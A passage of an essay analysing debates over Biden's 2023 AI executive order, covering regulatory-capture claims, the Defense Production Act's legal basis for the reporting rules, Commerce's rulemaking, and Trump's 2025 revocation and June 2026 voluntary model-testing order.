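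Mowshowitz was less careful with Bindu Reddy, the head of Abacus.AI, who disliked the order but wrote that "this isn't good for OpenAI". He presented this as a reply to everyone who would allege regulatory capture. It was one executive's guess. She reasoned that the privacy provisions would burden AI models but not search engines, making search engines more powerful. Her argument suggests that Google would benefit.

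NetChoice, a lobbying group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, is a better example for Mowshowitz. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, complained in Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'* that the order would stop new competitors from entering the market. Some of the companies the order would supposedly favour were therefore paying for a campaign against it.

Agustin Lebron thought the order would help OpenAI's competitors, who could build freely up to the reporting threshold. He also expected it to attract money and attention by showing that the government considered AI important, and concluded that it would speed up AI. Mowshowitz asked what wouldn't speed up AI by this logic. He preferred a narrower version of the argument from a federal employee, who expected colleagues to cite the order when asking permission to use AI in their agencies.

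### Thompson and Sinofsky

Ben Thompson and Steven Sinofsky argued most fully that the order was a case of regulatory capture. In Stratechery, Thompson counts each company's signatories to a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority: 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft, two junior employees from Meta, and none from Apple or Amazon. He concludes that the early winners in AI were the keenest to raise the alarm in Washington, though not worried enough to stop their own work.

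Thompson himself calls this analysis "ultra-cynical", and the evidence for it is weak. He says OpenAI benefits from alarm because it is ahead, and Google because it has been slow to release products. An explanation that fits both companies that are ahead and companies that are behind is hard to disprove. The signatories also included academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no leading AI company to protect. Thompson also misdescribes the order when he writes that companies could exceed its limits if they were "registered and approved", since the order didn't require them to get approval.

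His broader argument is better. He says that nobody can predict what people will do with a new technology, so governments should regulate it after it is invented, as an editor works on a finished draft. Mowshowitz considers this kind of objection reasonable but thinks it fails if the invention itself could kill everyone.

Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, imagines a government that feared large databases and let only IBM build them freely, under rules IBM had helped write. In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, he suspects, though he admits he is guessing, that the compute thresholds came from companies that testified to Congress and chose figures that wouldn't affect their own plans. He also counts 29 senior officials with a role in the order and argues that only the largest companies could deal with them all. Most of those officials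 were named to sit on a White House council that coordinated the agencies, so a start-up would not have had to deal with each of them.

He is more persuasive on the general cost of compliance. New companies already struggle to meet the security standards required to sell software, and stricter privacy rules would hurt them more than established companies that have already collected their data. (At the end of the essay, he recommends Mowshowitz's first post to anyone who wants a section-by-section reading.)

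Mowshowitz discussed Thompson's essay in that week's post, but he did not reply to Sinofsky in the roundup. He answered the capture argument most fully a week later, when he commented on *Politico*'s profile of Bruce Reed, who was in charge of Biden's AI policy. Reed had long been hostile to large technology companies, and Mowshowitz found it implausible that they had either bought or completely fooled him. He was also "rather confident" that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not got the threshold into the order. But he conceded that rules meant to restrain large companies often end up helping them.

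That is a reasonable answer to Thompson, who alleges a motive, but it barely addresses Sinofsky's point about compliance, which holds regardless of motive. Mowshowitz can reply that a report costs almost nothing compared with a training run of 10^26 operations, which was true in 2023, but the mandatory safety tests he hopes for would cost much more.

Avoiding regulation doesn't guarantee competition either. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that open models bring in start-ups and researchers, but that technology giants can also use openness to entrench their power. Thompson himself describes Meta's open models as a bet that others would innovate and Meta's apps would capture the value.

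Sinofsky was right about access to the White House. In May 2026 Trump invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign an AI order that disclaimed any mandatory authority. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a few last-minute calls stopped the signing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the retreat to pressure from technology billionaires, who used their influence to hold off even voluntary oversight. The capture theory predicts instead that the industry's most powerful people would want rules that burden their rivals. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

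## Whether the Defense Production Act was a lawful basis for the order

An executive order can bind private companies only as far as the Constitution or a statute allows. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require reports from companies, so if the DPA did not cover those reports, Biden had no power to demand them, even if requiring them was sensible.

### What the Act allows

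Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. Three of the original seven titles, or parts, remain:

- Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, make companies accept such orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III lets him expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
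- Title VII is a mixture of supporting powers. For example, it protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved, and it lets the government collect information.

Biden's order cites the Defense Production Act without naming a provision. In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identified section 705, in Title VII, as the main source of the order's authority. The Commerce Department cited the same section that September. Section 705 lets the president require reports from any person, and inspect books and property, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. It does not let him stop a company from training or releasing a model.

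The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would cripple national security, the economy or public health.

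### The objections in the roundup

Andrew Ng objected that the DPA is "typically reserved for war or national emergencies" and that using it made the government view AI in terms of security. His first point is weak as law because *The Defense Production Act of 1950* directs agencies to assess industry's capacity continuously, "under both peacetime and emergency conditions". His second point, about policy, is fair because relying on this statute meant Biden's officials had to justify safety reports as a defense measure.

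Wolfe also raised the DPA in *Reason*, quoting her colleague Ronald Bailey, who could not see how slowing American AI would help national defense when foreign competitors would be free to catch up. That objection holds only if the reports slow anyone down. Jeff Garzik complained of "arcane legal positioning" and, according to Mowshowitz, then invoked Godwin's Law, the adage that long online arguments end in comparisons with the Nazis.

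Brian Chau, whom Mowshowitz considered a voice of reason, thought the only tangible thing in the order was a registry of models and data centres, and he asked his lawyer friends whether anyone had to comply. Mowshowitz quoted him without answering, and wrote elsewhere in the roundup that he saw nothing to enforce yet. Companies would have to comply once Commerce sent them a demand under section 705. Anyone who wilfully refused would risk a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

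Suhail Doshi offered $100,000 to anyone who would sue if an agency tried to follow the order. Mowshowitz asked how such a lawsuit could work. He imagined Doshi's group suing a company for trying to file a report, or OpenAI filing one and Doshi somehow finding standing (the legal right to sue) to argue that the company didn't have to.

The mockery is partly deserved, because Doshi's own company was probably nowhere near the threshold and would have struggled to show any injury. A company that received a demand and did not want to answer it was the obvious plaintiff, but one was hard to find. The largest developers had little reason to sue over reports, and several had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share safety information.

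Mowshowitz was uneasy about the statute too. Near the top of the roundup, he wrote that "it is terrible that we keep Declaring Defense Production Act", and he credited *Reason* for raising the issue because he thought someone had to point out that such things matter in theory. He still approved of the reporting requirement, but he offered no legal argument for it. He never said whether he thought Biden had the authority, or what should happen if a good policy had a bad legal basis.

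He also left open how the government would move from requiring reports to imposing the binding limits he hoped for. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that a full licensing system for advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation. Officials could in theory use Title I to steer chips away from developers who failed to meet safety requirements, but the institute called that unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

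### Mehra's case that Biden exceeded the statute

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025) makes a detailed case against section 4.2. Ashley Mehra wrote it for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, while she was a law student at Yale. She accepts that section 705 is broad and that Biden could plausibly cite it. But the section 705 power exists to help enforce or administer the Act, which she reads as a means of keeping critical goods and services available for national defense. She concludes that the power doesn't cover a report that doesn't serve that purpose.

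She supports this reading with past uses of the DPA. Eisenhower used it to expand mining for the national stockpile, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump to get ventilators made during the Covid-19 pandemic. In each case the president wanted physical things for an identifiable need. She thinks presidents of both parties have also overstepped, as when Trump ordered meat-processing plants to stay open and Biden sped up the production of baby formula.

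She finds the AI order a poor fit with that record. Its stated concerns include fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have no clear connection to national defense. AI was not in short supply either. She suspects the government wanted the information mainly to prepare future regulation.

Finally, she argues that courts would be sceptical. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to let Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War. Under the more recent "major questions" doctrine, courts hesitate to find powers of vast economic or political significance in vague statutes. She also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision about one of President Clinton's orders, for the rule that an order needs a clear connection to the purpose of the statute behind it.

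Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. The concerns about fraud and jobs come from the order's general statement of purpose. Section 4.2 deals with the security of model weights, biological weapons, cyber attacks and similar dangers, which are much closer to national defense. Biden also cited a statute, which Truman did not do for his seizure. The court in *Reich* struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labour law, so the case is weak support for a strict test of purpose. It still shows that judges will review such orders.

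In her own proposals, Mehra also concedes that the Act can apply to AI companies. She thinks courts would probably defer to an order making them disclose security vulnerabilities, if the president framed it as protection against foreign adversaries. She would even let him require developers to train their models to counter cyber attacks, which is more than Biden asked of anyone. She therefore objects mainly to Biden's reasons and the breadth of his demands.

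### The case for the reporting duty

The government explained its reasoning in a Federal Register notice (2024). Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI models, and more capable models could improve all these products. The government therefore needs to know which companies are building such models, and whether it should encourage more of them. The military can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable, so the government also needs safety test results and security details. And it has to prepare for adversaries who use similar models to develop weapons.

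This argument connects every item in section 4.2 to the defense industry. It also answers Mehra's point about scarcity, because one purpose of surveying an industry is to find shortages before they cause harm. But the argument has no obvious limit, since the same logic would let the government demand safety reports from the makers of almost any technology the military might want to buy.

The Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious", including the claims that the DPA is about production rather than restriction and that AI was not a national emergency. Commerce has long used section 705 of the act to survey defense-related industries, and it surveyed the AI industry in 1994. But those surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". The institute found this unusual and thought such an aggressive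 peacetime use of section 705 raised potentially troubling questions about executive overreach.

Section 705 probably supported a survey of the few companies training very large models. A permanent system for collecting safety results was more open to legal challenge, especially because officials did not always describe it as a study of industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge, said the information would be vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". That sounds like regulation, the kind of purpose Mehra says the Act does not cover.

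### What Commerce did with the power

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to notify the government every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that they planned within the next six months. The government would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

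Commerce estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the work would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year. Commerce had an interest in keeping its estimate low, but the true figure would have to be many times higher before the cost looked like a major question for the economy.

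The proposal gives some support to people who feared a regulatory ratchet. It would have turned a single survey into quarterly reports, with an open-ended list of topics the government could ask about. A company that stopped all reportable activity would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. This is far more than the line or two that Mowshowitz thought would be enough for an obviously safe system. But Commerce also proposed to narrow the definition of a reportable cluster by raising the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

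The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit as of July 2024, nine months after Doshi's offer. Trump revoked the order before Commerce had finished the rule, and no court ruled on section 4.2.

### The revocation and Yglesias's warning

Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, suggested in 2023 that journalists shouldn't cover the administration's work on AI safety much, because raising its profile would "induce Republicans to oppose it". Mowshowitz joked that Yglesias was leaving the coverage to him, "in the right amount of obscurity".

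Republicans did come to oppose the order. Some elected officials questioned its use of the DPA, and Trump promised to repeal it and did so on his first day back in office. Three days later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he issued a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

Yglesias was right about the opposition, but publicity may not have caused it. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, many of them much less famous.

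Republican objections to the DPA did not last. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's use of Title VII. He wrote that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, but didn't make every demand lawful.

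This lends some support to Mowshowitz's remark about presidents who keep declaring the DPA. Title I already existed, so Hegseth could have made the same threat without Biden's order, but each use of the Act makes the next one look more normal. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* had urged Congress to consider narrowing the powers before renewing them.

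### Trump's order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration wanted to examine powerful models before release, largely because Anthropic's Mythos had proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the DPA was an unlikely basis for requiring such examinations. They described Title VII's information power as a way to examine companies' records and find weak points in supply chains, and did not think it could be used to make a company hand over a model. They recommended voluntary testing instead.

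Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention the DPA and does not need to, because it requires nothing of AI developers.

| | Biden's section 4.2 | Trump's section 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's part | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
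| How it selects models | Public thresholds for training compute | A classified test, with the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models qualify |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyber attacks, self-replication and others | Cyber attacks |

The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so the wait before general release could be longer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told journalists that the order expressly forbids a compulsory licensing system. That overstates the licensing clause, section 3(c), which only says that section 3 doesn't create the power to set one up, so a later order or law still could.

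The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form but pointed to the significant machinery behind it. Mowshowitz called it a de facto licensing requirement, arguing that no leading company would dare to refuse, and announced "The Prior Restraint Era". He had evidence for this. Platformer reported that, before any order existed, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120.

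His argument now resembled Adam Thierer's warning about back-door regulation, which he had dismissed as uninformative in 2023. But he had new reasons for concern, including the secret test, the NSA's central role and the government's say over who gets early access. He also objected that the order covered only cyber threats, and he wanted Congress to replace it with a proper law, though he still preferred the order to nothing. In hindsight, he saw the parts of Biden's order about advanced models as a missed chance to regulate in a way that was hard to abuse.

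Ng was more comfortable with Trump's order. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), he called it "a close call" but a reasonable compromise, and found the voluntary sharing of models helpful. He thought earlier campaigns for regulation had relied on science-fiction stories about extinction, whereas Mythos posed a legitimate risk because attackers might exploit flaws before defenders could fix them. This was a change from his 2023 position, because the order was mainly about security and officials would test models before anyone had built an application with them.
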